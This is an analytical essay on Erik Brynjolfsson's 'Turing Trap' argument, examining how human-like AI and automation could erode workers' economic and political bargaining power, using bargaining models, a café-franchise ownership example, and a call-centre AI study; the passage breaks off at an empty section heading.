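# Erik Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap": Automation and Workers' Political Bargaining Power

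## The essay's argument and its example of an automated ancient Greece

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and co-founded the company Workhelix. He has written since the 1990s about how computers affect firms and wages, most prominently in two books with Andrew McAfee, *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014).

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that AI designed to do what people already do could concentrate wealth and power so much that people without them would lose the means to improve their position. The essay appeared in the spring 2022 issue of Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, months before ChatGPT was released. Manyika (2022), in *Getting AI Right*, introduces the issue as the journal's first on AI since 1988. Its twenty-five essays include two others that deal with automation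 and incomes, one by Michael Spence and one by Laura Tyson and John Zysman.

The Turing Trap is named after the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Machines now pass this test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then choose which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual person. Brynjolfsson worries about the wider habit of taking human performance as the target for AI.

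Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, which uses machines to replace people in tasks they already do, from augmentation, which uses machines to let people do more or do things they could not do before. In a related distinction, economists call a machine a substitute for labour if it lowers the value of a worker's contribution and a complement if it raises that value. A bulldozer is a complement because an employer will pay more for a worker who can drive one than for a worker with a shovel.

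Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a share of output because others would lose something if one withdrew. Political bargaining power is a group's ability to win favourable laws and public spending through votes, organisation or the threat of withdrawing cooperation. Brynjolfsson is concerned with "human-like" AI (HLAI), a term he prefers to "human-level" because intelligence does not lie on one scale. A 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than any human, and chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans do.

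### Five steps into the trap

The argument about power runs as follows.

1. Developers build AI to match human abilities, and machines become better substitutes for labour.
2. An employer who has such a machine loses less when a worker leaves, so the value of workers' contributions falls.
3. Income moves from workers to the people who own, finance and design the machines.
4. Concentrated economic power brings concentrated political power.
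5. The losers, who now lack both, cannot reverse the result.

The Turing Trap is the state at the end of step 5. Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but thinks the recipients would have little power to stop whoever controls the technology from cutting them off later. Brynjolfsson (2026), in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, uses the name more loosely, for the temptation to mimic and replace people. The 2022 version is the stronger claim, because people can still resist a temptation.

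The evidence is weaker for the later steps. For steps 2 and 3, Brynjolfsson cites research showing that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has declined, and that average real wages fell over forty years for Americans with only a high school education. He ranks changes in technology as the biggest cause, ahead of trade, but gives no source for the ranking. The figures make it plausible that technology can shift income in this way, but they predate the kind of AI he is worried about and don't show whether human-like AI will do it again. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson saw "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected an effect on entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which relays a Washington Post interview.

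For step 4, Brynjolfsson uses a saying attributed to the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or concentrated wealth but not both. He also draws on a theory of ownership, which holds that whoever controls an asset essential to a business can demand a higher income and a voice in decisions. This theory explains influence inside the firm, but extending it to votes and legislation takes a further argument, and Brynjolfsson mostly just asserts the connection.

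Step 5 rests on an analogy with free trade. Economists proposed opening markets and compensating the losers out of the gains, but the winners dropped the compensation as they gained power. This is a fair reason to be wary of promised compensation. However, Brynjolfsson also says that the resentment fed a populist backlash, which led to import tariffs. People whose labour had lost value still had enough political power to overturn a policy the winners wanted, which is some evidence against the trap.

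### A bargain between two people

A machine can lower workers' pay before anyone switches it on, as a simple bargaining example shows. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the essay.

Suppose a worker and an owner together produce 100, and neither produces anything alone. The Shapley value, one standard rule for dividing the output, gives each of them their marginal contribution, meaning what they add when they arrive, averaged over the two possible orders of arrival. The worker adds 0 when arriving first and 100 when arriving second, so the worker gets 50. The owner also gets 50 by the same calculation.

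Now the owner acquires a machine and can produce 90 without the worker. Together they still produce 100, and the worker is as skilled as before, but a worker who arrives second adds only 10. The worker's average contribution therefore falls to 5, and the owner takes 95.

If the machine lets the owner produce 90 alone but also raises what the owner and worker produce together to 200, the worker who arrives second adds 110 and gets half of that, 55.

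| | Owner alone | Together | Worker gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine replaces most of the worker | 90 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Machine also raises joint output | 90 | 200 | 55 | 145 |
| Machine is useless without the worker | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, the worker gets half the gap between the "together" and "owner alone" columns. So a machine that can do most of the job may still leave the worker better off, if it raises the "together" figure by more than the "owner alone" figure.

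In the third row, the worker's pay rises from 50 to 55, but the worker's share of output falls from a half to a little over a quarter. Steps 1 and 2 are about pay, but step 4 is about concentration, for which the share matters more. Workers could therefore grow richer and still move towards the trap.

### Ancient Greece and the bookshop

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more total value than automation, regardless of how that value is divided. He imagines that 3,500 years ago Daedalus, the legendary craftsman the journal is named after, led a team of engineers who automated every task the Greeks were then doing. Machines would herd the sheep, make the pots, weave the tunics and repair the carts. When someone fell ill, machines would burn the incense and do the chanting.

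Labour productivity, the value of output per hour of work, would approach infinity as the hours worked fell towards zero. The Greeks would have as much leisure as they liked, but they would still die of the same diseases, because automating an incense ritual would not make it cure more people. Even free pots and carts would bring them only limited benefits. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from goods and services that were unavailable even to ancient kings.

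I̶t is hard to disagree with that as far as it goes.

The ancient Greece example shows that new goods are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones, but not that making new goods requires people. The machines in the story can do only what Greeks were already doing, and none of them can invent. Brynjolfsson counts tools for invention as augmentation, which assumes a human inventor. If Greece had automated invention too, it might have had antibiotics while its citizens had no bargaining power.

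The same gap appears in the essay's only diagram, which has three nested regions. The smallest contains the human tasks that machines could automate. It sits inside the region of tasks that humans can do, which sits inside a much larger region of new tasks that humans can do with the help of machines. Brynjolfsson did not base the sizes on measurements, and he includes no region for new tasks that machines could do by themselves.

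Brynjolfsson repeats his point about value with a modern example. Jeff Bezos could have "automated" the bookshop by replacing the cashiers with robots, which might have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how people find, judge and buy books, with a far larger selection, customer reviews and ordering from home at any hour. The example shows well where the money is, but it is an odd illustration of augmentation because the people with new abilities are the customers. The argument about bargaining power needs workers to become more valuable, and the example doesn't cover what happened to them.

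Brynjolfsson supports the claim with two historical figures. The first is that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which he takes as a sign that machines have mostly complemented labour. His endnote, however, covers only building labourers in Great Britain, whose real wage rose from 16 times subsistence in 1820 to 167 times in 2000.

The second figure is that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the research behind it, covers the United States and gives roughly 60 percent of employment in 2018. Autor and his colleagues looked for new job titles by comparing successive editions of the index that census staff use to classify job descriptions. The Census Bureau does not count the workers under each title, so they assumed that the share of an occupation's workers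 in new jobs matches the share of its titles that are new. A new title can also mark an old activity that has become common enough to list, such as "tattooer", added in 1950, or "sommelier", added in 2010. The figure is a rough but decent indication that work keeps changing.

Autor and colleagues then matched the text of US patents against descriptions of occupations, separating patents that resemble what workers produce (augmentation) from those that resemble the tasks workers perform (automation). New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were frequent. Automation patents brought no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations they affected. The damage from automation also seems to have grown over the past four decades, while the boost from augmentation has not, though Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too coarse to settle this.

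Brynjolfsson notes that when jet engines made pilots more productive, demand for flights rose so much that airlines needed more pilots. He calls this pattern comforting but warns against relying on it, because the technologies now under development differ from earlier ones. His endnote to the passage mentions pilotless aircraft.

### Why automation gets more than its due

Brynjolfsson thinks that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers each have reasons to favour automation even if augmentation creates more value, so they may not pursue augmentation without encouragement.

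Philosophers had a long quarrel with technologists and kept listing tasks that they said no computer could ever do, from chess to poetry, each of which is a ready-made research project. Such tasks also suit a professor who needs a topic for a graduate student, because anything humans already do is certainly possible and probably useful. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, think too much AI research is still devoted to automation, and they blame the culture of computer science as well as economic incentives. Unger works at the laboratory that Brynjolfsson directs, so their agreement with him is not fully independent.

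Managers like automation because it is easy to organise and test. They can swap a machine into one existing task and measure the difference without rethinking the rest of the business. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company, and investors like firms that can grow without hiring. Policy-makers have also encouraged automation, at least in the United States, by taxing labour more heavily than equipment.

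Economists' standard reason to expect markets to solve such problems is the first fundamental welfare theorem, which holds that, under certain conditions, market prices lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Brynjolfsson points out that these conditions fail for innovations that change what an economy can produce and for externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. When a firm lays someone off, the worker's family and town bear part of the cost, and Brynjolfsson links fading opportunities to alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse.

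The first failure shows only that the market may get innovation wrong, and a further argument is needed to show that it errs towards automation. The second gives firms a reason to automate too much, because they do not bear the whole cost.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a more exact case for excess automation. It models *N* identical firms that each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate with AI. Automating a task saves the firm *s* in costs and removes *ℓ* of spending from the market, because the displaced worker buys less. The firm keeps all of *s* but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Let *k* measure how quickly tasks get harder to automate. Each firm then automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* would maximise the firms' combined profits, provided both fractions are between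 0 and 1. The excess is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's numerical example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product and recover 30 percent of lost wages from other sources. With a very large number of competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for the firms themselves. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much without this assumption. Firms in the model choose only how much to automate, so the model supports Brynjolfsson's claim that there is too much automation but has no bearing on his claim that there is too little augmentation.

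"The solution is not to slow down technology," Brynjolfsson writes. He would instead remove the extra incentives for automation, through measures such as taxes and training, and replace the Turing test with goals that neither people nor machines have reached. In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) later developed one version of this idea, "centaur evaluations", which score humans and AI on tasks they solve jointly.

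### Is the Turing test to blame?

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects that the essay blames a thought experiment for what economic institutions do. Turing did outline a research programme for machines that could learn well enough to pass his test, but on this reading he used the imitation game to illustrate a larger argument about the power of digital computers, not as an end in itself. He had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, and turned to conversation because critics such as Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as mere rule-following. Machines were imitating human work long before Turing proposed his test. Nineteenth-century knitting frames made cloth that ordinary buyers could not tell from handmade cloth. The frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also put several other craftsmen out of work.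 Gonçalves would rather question the socioeconomic model that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power at all.

He seems to be right about the history, and the five steps work just as well without Turing, since a knitting frame could start the sequence as well as a chatbot could. The charge that the essay ignores institutions is less fair. Brynjolfsson says that the division of gains depends on economic rules and norms as well as on how people deploy the technology, and policy-makers are one of the three groups he blames.

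Gonçalves and Brynjolfsson disagree about whether democratic control of the technology or workers' power comes first. Gonçalves complains that talk of a trap hides the possibility of democratic control. Brynjolfsson would have to reply with step 5, that democratic control needs people with enough power to insist on it, and he thinks much of that power comes from being needed at work. If he is wrong about that, and votes and organisation keep their force when labour loses its value, then a society could automate as much as it liked and decide politically how to divide the proceeds.

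## A café franchise: how copied knowledge moves power from workers to owners

The essay's best support for linking economic to political power is an argument about who holds useful knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the scattered local knowledge an economy depends on. Brynjolfsson adds that no human brain can hold more than a small fraction of the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business. Firms therefore had to rely on the knowledge of many people, which gave those people some power.

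Much of a person's knowledge is inalienable, meaning that nobody else can know everything that person knows and the law provides no way to transfer ownership of it. Knowledge is alienable when someone other than the person who learned it can record, copy and own it. Brynjolfsson worries that machines make inalienable knowledge alienable.

Brynjolfsson connects knowledge to power through a theory of ownership from the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. Owners have bargaining power because no contract can cover every situation, and the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the situations the contract leaves out. A café manager has similar power if only she knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, because she takes that knowledge with her when she leaves.

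### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modeled this formally in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. One of their examples is a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the local cuisine and finding suppliers. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, the averaging rule used in the bargain between a worker and an owner.

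Each party keeps only part of what its effort earns, so each tends to make too little of it. The best ownership arrangement is the one that does most to correct this. The answer depends on two quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It measures how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters runs both cafés together than when it has only hers.
- α (alpha) is the manager's autonomy. It is the fraction of that effort's yield that she could get with her café but without headquarters.

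Suppose, for illustration, that a manager spends an extra week learning local tastes, which adds 60 to what she and headquarters can earn from her café. With an α of 0.2, it adds 12 to what she could earn alone. The Shapley value gives a weight of one sixth to what she achieves with headquarters only and one half to what she achieves alone. The remaining third goes to what all three parties achieve together, which does not depend on who owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

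If she owns her café, the extra week brings her 60/6 + 12/2 = 16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, so the second term is zero. But headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, which multiplies the first term by λ and gives her 10λ. This is more than 16 if λ is above 1.6. The general condition is λ > 1 + 3α. When this holds, central ownership produces more in total, because headquarters' own incentives are also stronger when it owns the cafés. Central ownership can still be better when λ is lower, for example if headquarters' effort is especially valuable.

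Now suppose that a café is worthless without the knowledge in its manager's head. If headquarters owns both cafés but has reached a deal with only one manager, it can run only one café. It then has nothing to coordinate, and its reward falls to 10. Headquarters therefore has the same incentives whether it or the managers own the cafés. The managers should own them, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of ownership.

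AI makes a café manager's knowledge alienable, so headquarters can own a copy of it along with the café. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again.

| Owner of the cafés | Managers' knowledge | λ | Manager's reward for the extra week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Private or copied | Any | 16 |
| Headquarters | Private | Any | 10 |
| Headquarters | Copied | 1.5 | 15 |
| Headquarters | Copied | 2 | 20 |

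Copying knowledge therefore does not by itself determine who should own the cafés. In the third row, headquarters has all the knowledge it wants, but the managers still have better incentives as owners.

Hayek also doubted that any one mind could process so much information, even with access to all of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this as a limit on how many cafés headquarters can handle. The coordination gain then arises only in those cafés, so it has to be larger to make up for the others. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 50 needs a λ above about 2.4. If AI lets it handle all 100, a λ above about 1.2 is enough.

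Mrs. Fields Cookies did something similar in the 1980s, before modern AI. It built a system at headquarters that sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

### What the manager loses

The model ranks arrangements by total output and does not show that managers end up poorer. In the last row of the table, the manager's extra effort earns her more than it would if she owned the café. The parties also choose the arrangement together at the start, so headquarters could pay her for giving up ownership.

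An earlier, simpler example is closer to the essay's claim. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) imagined a wholesaler and a retailer whose joint revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts. Each bears a cost equal to half the square of their own effort. At first, each has knowledge the other needs, so they split the revenue equally. Each puts in an effort of 1/4 and earns 3/32 after costs.

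Then the wholesaler's software learns to predict local demand as well as the retailer can. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain with the retailer and can hire it for just enough to cover its effort. Both now put in an effort of 1/2, and the total surplus rises from 3/16 to 1/4. The wholesaler gets all of it. The retailer still receives 1/8 but works twice as hard, so its surplus falls to zero.

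The example shows that an efficient change can still strip one side of its bargaining power. The retailer loses all of its power because it has no other source of it in the example, such as a second wholesaler competing for its services. The example is also about a shopkeeper, and the café model is about managers who might own their cafés. Neither includes the barista, who would probably not own the café in any case.

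### Knowledge can also travel outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, Goldfarb objects that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, and that many local decisions are already in the franchise manual. AI could give a café owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and the owner might then do without the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also expects the technology to spread widely, since 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

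Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that copying can make local ownership feasible where it was not before. But they argue that headquarters will still have the advantage when the cafés depend heavily on one another and managers can achieve little alone.

That answer assumes a low α, but Goldfarb expects AI to raise α. If a manager with good software could achieve 80 percent alone, headquarters would need a λ above 3.4. So the disagreement is about whether AI will raise the gains from coordination faster than it raises what people can do alone, and neither side measures these. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the four largest firms' share of US retailing has grown from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits their prediction, but most of that growth came before the AI they are writing about.

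Goldfarb's other examples of decentralisation are Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where thousands of small sellers make their own decisions. These examples are less reassuring about bargaining power, because the sellers depend on an asset that the platform owns.

### Workers who train their replacement

Firms often need a worker's help to copy what the worker knows, and this gives the worker some power for a while. Gans and Landry (2026) modelled this in *Training Your Replacement*, starting from a standard theory in which firms pay workers more than those workers could get elsewhere, so that the threat of dismissal makes them work. Economists call the worker's gain from having the job a rent.

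Gans and Landry then added an AI system that learns from the worker. The worker can shirk, cooperate, or obstruct the training while still doing the job, for instance by dealing with customers through channels the firm does not record. A worker who cooperates eventually loses the job. Someone who expects to lose the job anyway has less to fear from dismissal, so the firm has to offer a larger rent. The worker is therefore better off than if the AI did not exist, as long as the firm still wants to hire anyone.

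If the AI learns quickly, the firm may find the wage needed to hire a worker too high and leave the job empty, so the AI never learns it. Other firms may deliberately slow the training. A bonus paid to the worker when training is complete solves the firm's problem. If the bonus is at least as large as the rent the worker would have had without AI, the worker's gain disappears and training goes ahead at full speed. But the promise is hard to believe because the firm can later deny that this particular worker's cooperation completed the system.

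Their opening example is Meta, which in April 2026 installed software to record employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data. It was then cutting a tenth of its workforce, about 8,000 jobs according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It suspended the programme only after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta says participation will be optional if the programme restarts.

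The petition won a small concession, and Meta's further retreat seems to have resulted from the leak. Meta also dropped a larger plan to replace staff with AI. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60 percent, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents fell short. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) partly credits the employees' rebellion. Both explanations fit Brynjolfsson's argument, since a rebellion is most effective while the company still needs the employees who rebel.

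Workers are in a much weaker position once their knowledge has been copied. Gans and Landry expect that wages could rise while a system learns and then fall for those who remain. One remedy is to bargain together before handing over what they know. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes organisations that would negotiate with AI companies over how their members' information is used and paid for. The proposal is mainly meant for journalists, researchers and artists. Café managers could try the same, but it would help them only with knowledge that headquarters had not already copied.

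### From the firm to the state

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise that a headquarters can gain power over café managers without gaining power over voters, so they base their political conclusions on three channels outside the model. Large firms can lobby more effectively. Firms that run AI systems for search and summaries can influence what the public reads. And if AI makes education less rewarding, people may acquire fewer of the skills that go with taking part in politics. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with moving from the model to these conclusions and leaves others to judge it.

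For the first channel, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy from 1981 to 2002 with surveys of who supported them. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five affluent Americans favoured, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favoured. The views of average citizens made almost no difference once Gilens and Page took account of the affluent and of interest groups.

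This is decent evidence that money brings influence, but it fits poorly with the Turing Trap argument, because employers needed most of those average citizens throughout the period and being needed apparently brought them little say over policy. The study also didn't cover technology, so it isn't evidence that automation makes matters worse. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call the third channel, the effect on civic engagement, an open question.

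### Living on transfers

The essay's more direct argument is about people who have no work to withhold. Suppose machines do nearly everything and the state supports the population through transfers, which are payments that don't depend on current work, such as a universal basic income. If the people who control the technology decide to pay less, the recipients can object, but they can't halt production.

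In Brynjolfsson's free-trade precedent, the people hurt by trade had enough political power to obstruct it but not enough to get the compensation they had been promised. People who live on transfers would need the power to secure a payment and keep it coming every year.

In a public conversation at the Brookings Institution in November 2022, the economist Anton Korinek asked Brynjolfsson whether we should "free labor rather than augment labor". Korinek said that economic models treat work as a burden, and that people depend on it largely because societies are too stingy to share resources in another way. He added that paid labour has been the main source of income for only about 250 years, so defending it now might just reflect attachment to the status quo.

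Brynjolfsson replied that many people find work fulfilling, and that places where disability and welfare payments have replaced wages have some of the highest rates of death from suicide, drugs and alcohol. These places have also lost their employers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm comes from idleness and how much from general decline. His main reply, about stability, was that a society in which people can strike or change jobs will tend to give them a share, whereas a basic income leaves them "at the mercy" of other people's benevolence.

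He then conceded that he expected people to remain indispensable for only a few decades, after which new institutions would have to give them political power that didn't depend on being needed. He did not think this was a problem for 2022 "or even 2030". On this view, augmentation postpones Korinek's question. By 2025 the question had become more pressing in Brynjolfsson's own work, since his chapter with Hitzig assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work. The chapter mentions citizens' assemblies, social wealth funds and universal dividends as possible responses, without endorsing any of them.

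### Votes and unions

One could answer that people already have such an institution in the vote, which doesn't depend on being useful to an employer. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work and could not hurt the economy by striking, yet elected governments find it very hard to cut their pensions. People can evidently be dependent in the way Brynjolfsson describes and still have a lot of political power.

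But pensioners have advantages that a permanently unneeded population would lack. They can say they earned their pensions, and they have allies among workers, who expect to retire and still have some bargaining power. The test shows that votes can protect a large minority that does not work, but not that they would protect a majority against the owners of everything it lives on.

A different objection is that technology was never the main source of workers' weakness. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame the decline of unions, a minimum wage that lost its value and policies that tolerated high unemployment. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when unemployment was low and ordinary workers' wages rose strongly even as the internet was transforming business and productivity was growing quickly. They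 therefore want governments to make it easier to organise unions and to keep unemployment low, and they see little use in labour policies specific to AI.

This seriously challenges Brynjolfsson's unsourced ranking of technology as the biggest cause of falling wages, but it does less to weaken his warning about the future. Bivens and Zipperer measure technology by productivity, which rises with both automation and augmentation, so the 1990s boom may have been the kind of progress he wants. And unions get their leverage mainly from the threat to strike. Legal protection for strikes doesn't make them costly to an employer whose machines can do the job. The Roosevelt Institute, which also supports stronger organising rights, accepts that where a technology eliminates many jobs, those rights could reduce the harm to workers but not prevent it.

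In a summary of a webinar with Bivens and Zipperer, their think tank, the Economic Policy Institute (2026), describes its alarm about AI as "pretty low", but says that if AI does devalue labour, "ownership has to be redistributed". Redistributing ownership fits the theory behind the café model better than transfers do, because an owner has a right of control as well as an income. Workers would still need enough political power to achieve this, and if Brynjolfsson is right, they should do so while employers still need them.

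## A call centre: can automation be told apart from augmentation?

Brynjolfsson's favourite example of augmentation is a call centre. In his 2022 conversation with Korinek, he praised Cresta, a company whose software follows the exchange between a customer and a human agent and suggests what the agent might say next. The agent still answers the customer, and can use, edit or ignore the suggestion.

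Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured the effects of such an assistant in *Generative AI at Work* (2023, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025). They studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions for a large business-software company. Agents got the assistant at different times in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people ran the training sessions and managers did not want a whole team away at once. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had just received it with colleagues still waiting for it, while adjusting for experience and lasting differences between agents.

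Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, or 0.30 more on a base of 1.97. The gain was 36 percent for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth gained nothing, and their resolution rate and customer ratings slipped slightly. Managers had some say in who got the assistant first, which could have distorted the comparison, but 22 agents chosen at random for an earlier pilot improved by a similar amount. Some of the gain came from learning. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it.

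The novices improved largely because the assistant passed on what experts know. Its developers trained it on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. In the café model's terms, the firm had made its best agents' knowledge alienable.

Consider a veteran who resolves three problems an hour and gains nothing from the tool. Without it, newcomers had reached only about 2.5 an hour after eight to ten months. With it, they passed 3 after five months. The veteran is as good as ever and much easier to replace. (These are raw averages for different groups of agents, so the timings are rough.)

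We don't know whether pay rose with productivity, because the data do not cover wages, the firm's total demand for labour or the kind of people it hired. A 15 percent productivity gain lets the firm handle the same number of chats with 13 percent fewer hours of work, so jobs are safe only if the number of chats also grows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ask whether firms should pay workers for the data that trains these systems. The top agents began following the system's suggestions more often, so later versions could have fewer original answers to train on.

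### Whose tasks does the machine take?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, think that researchers and policy-makers should stop using the distinction between automation and augmentation as a guide. They open with the automatic telephone switch, which was clearly meant to replace people. Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century American undertaker, invented it, allegedly because he believed that the local telephone operator was sending his callers to her husband, a rival undertaker. The operator's job, which once employed over 200,000 Americans, has since almost disappeared.

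But most jobs combine several tasks, and automating the one that needs a scarce skill can open the rest of the job to other people. Agrawal and his colleagues show this with a model adapted from one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the model, a product needs equal amounts of two tasks. Only some workers have the skill for the first task, but anyone can do the second.

In a version with illustrative numbers, one worker in three has the skill for the first task. Each worker has two hours and could earn 0.6 in that time from self-employment. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each task produces 1, and so earns between 0.6 and 1. The other two workers are not good enough at the first task to be worth hiring.

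Now AI takes over the first task. All three workers can spend both hours on the second, which would yield 2 per worker. Splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes a quarter of that, leaving 1.5, and the AI costs a fifth of the remainder, leaving 1.2. Firms now want all three workers, so they bid pay up to 1.2. The unskilled workers' income doubles, the skilled worker's rises a little, and the premium for skill disappears.

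Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. In their version of the Turing Trap, everyone already has the skill, so there is nobody new to bring in, and pay falls when the AI is expensive or splitting the job wastes a lot.

The good result also depends on how much the seller of the AI can charge. If the seller could charge three fifths of the output instead of one fifth, only 0.6 would be left for each worker, and the two unskilled workers would be back where they started. Agrawal and his colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have that much market power, but Brynjolfsson's argument depends almost entirely on the answer.

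Their example of wider access is taxi driving. London drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the streets for a test called the Knowledge, and now anyone with a phone can find the route. Taxi drivers' wages fell. But the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber.

This reply is convincing on access to work but weaker on bargaining power, because workers are easy to replace when almost anyone can do their job. The new drivers also depend on an app they don't own. The landscaper in another example from *The Turing Transformation* is better placed. He wrote emails such as "Sally I am starts work at yours monday from dave", and his mentor used AI to turn them into polished ones. If the customers are his own, he probably keeps most of the extra income from the better emails.

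Agrawal and his colleagues classify the call-centre assistant as automation, since it does what skilled agents were already doing. Brynjolfsson calls it augmentation. Both descriptions are accurate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to encourage one and discourage the other. Augmentation also does not reliably spread income. Computers and the internet did things no human could do, and they mainly helped people who were already well educated and well paid.

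Brynjolfsson had conceded much of this to Korinek in 2022. He said that a substitute at one level of a system may be a complement at another, and that he did not want to "sit on some hill" telling firms what to build. He preferred broad incentives, mainly in the tax system, that would leave the decisions to millions of managers and engineers, as a carbon tax does. This works well if the aim is only to stop favouring machines over people. He also suggested going further and rewarding augmentation, but a tax office would then have to decide whether the call-centre assistant counts as automation or augmentation.

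### The last step

Korinek raised a harder problem. When a process has several necessary steps, automating some of them makes the remaining human steps more valuable, but automating all of them makes the human worthless to the process.

Suppose a product takes ten one-hour steps, so one worker makes one unit in ten hours. If machines take over five steps, the worker makes two units in the same time. If they take over nine, the worker makes ten. Each hour of human work looks more valuable as the machines improve, until they take over the tenth step too. Korinek inferred that progress within an industry tends to augment workers at first and automate their work later. He added that the Turing Trap may be unavoidable in the long run because the human brain's abilities are finite.

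If he is right, steady employment is weak evidence that workers are safe, because we would also expect it shortly before they were replaced.

Brynjolfsson replied that when one link in the chain is automated, another may become valuable. A tractor, for example, still needs a driver, "at least for a while". Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told him that machines might do most of what humans can do by 2029, but Brynjolfsson held to his own forecast of a few decades. In the meantime, he saw plenty of work that only people could do, such as childcare, elder care, deliveries, teaching, the arts and innovation.

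*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites two measures of AI's progress since then. AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. By 2025, AI matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. At that pace, a few decades looks like an overestimate, at least for work done at a computer.

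Another reason for calm in the essay was that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had examined 950 occupations and found none that AI could automate completely. Radiology is the usual example, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) retells its history. Ten years earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals can now choose from more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet they can't find enough radiologists. Reading a scan is only part of the job, which also includes checking the patient's history, judging how urgent the case is and signing the report.

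But an occupation can survive while most of the jobs in it disappear. If machines take over nine of the ten steps and customers want only twice as much of the product, the industry needs a fifth of its former workers. The number of occupations that AI can fully automate is therefore a poor guide to how many people will have work.

### Fewer first jobs

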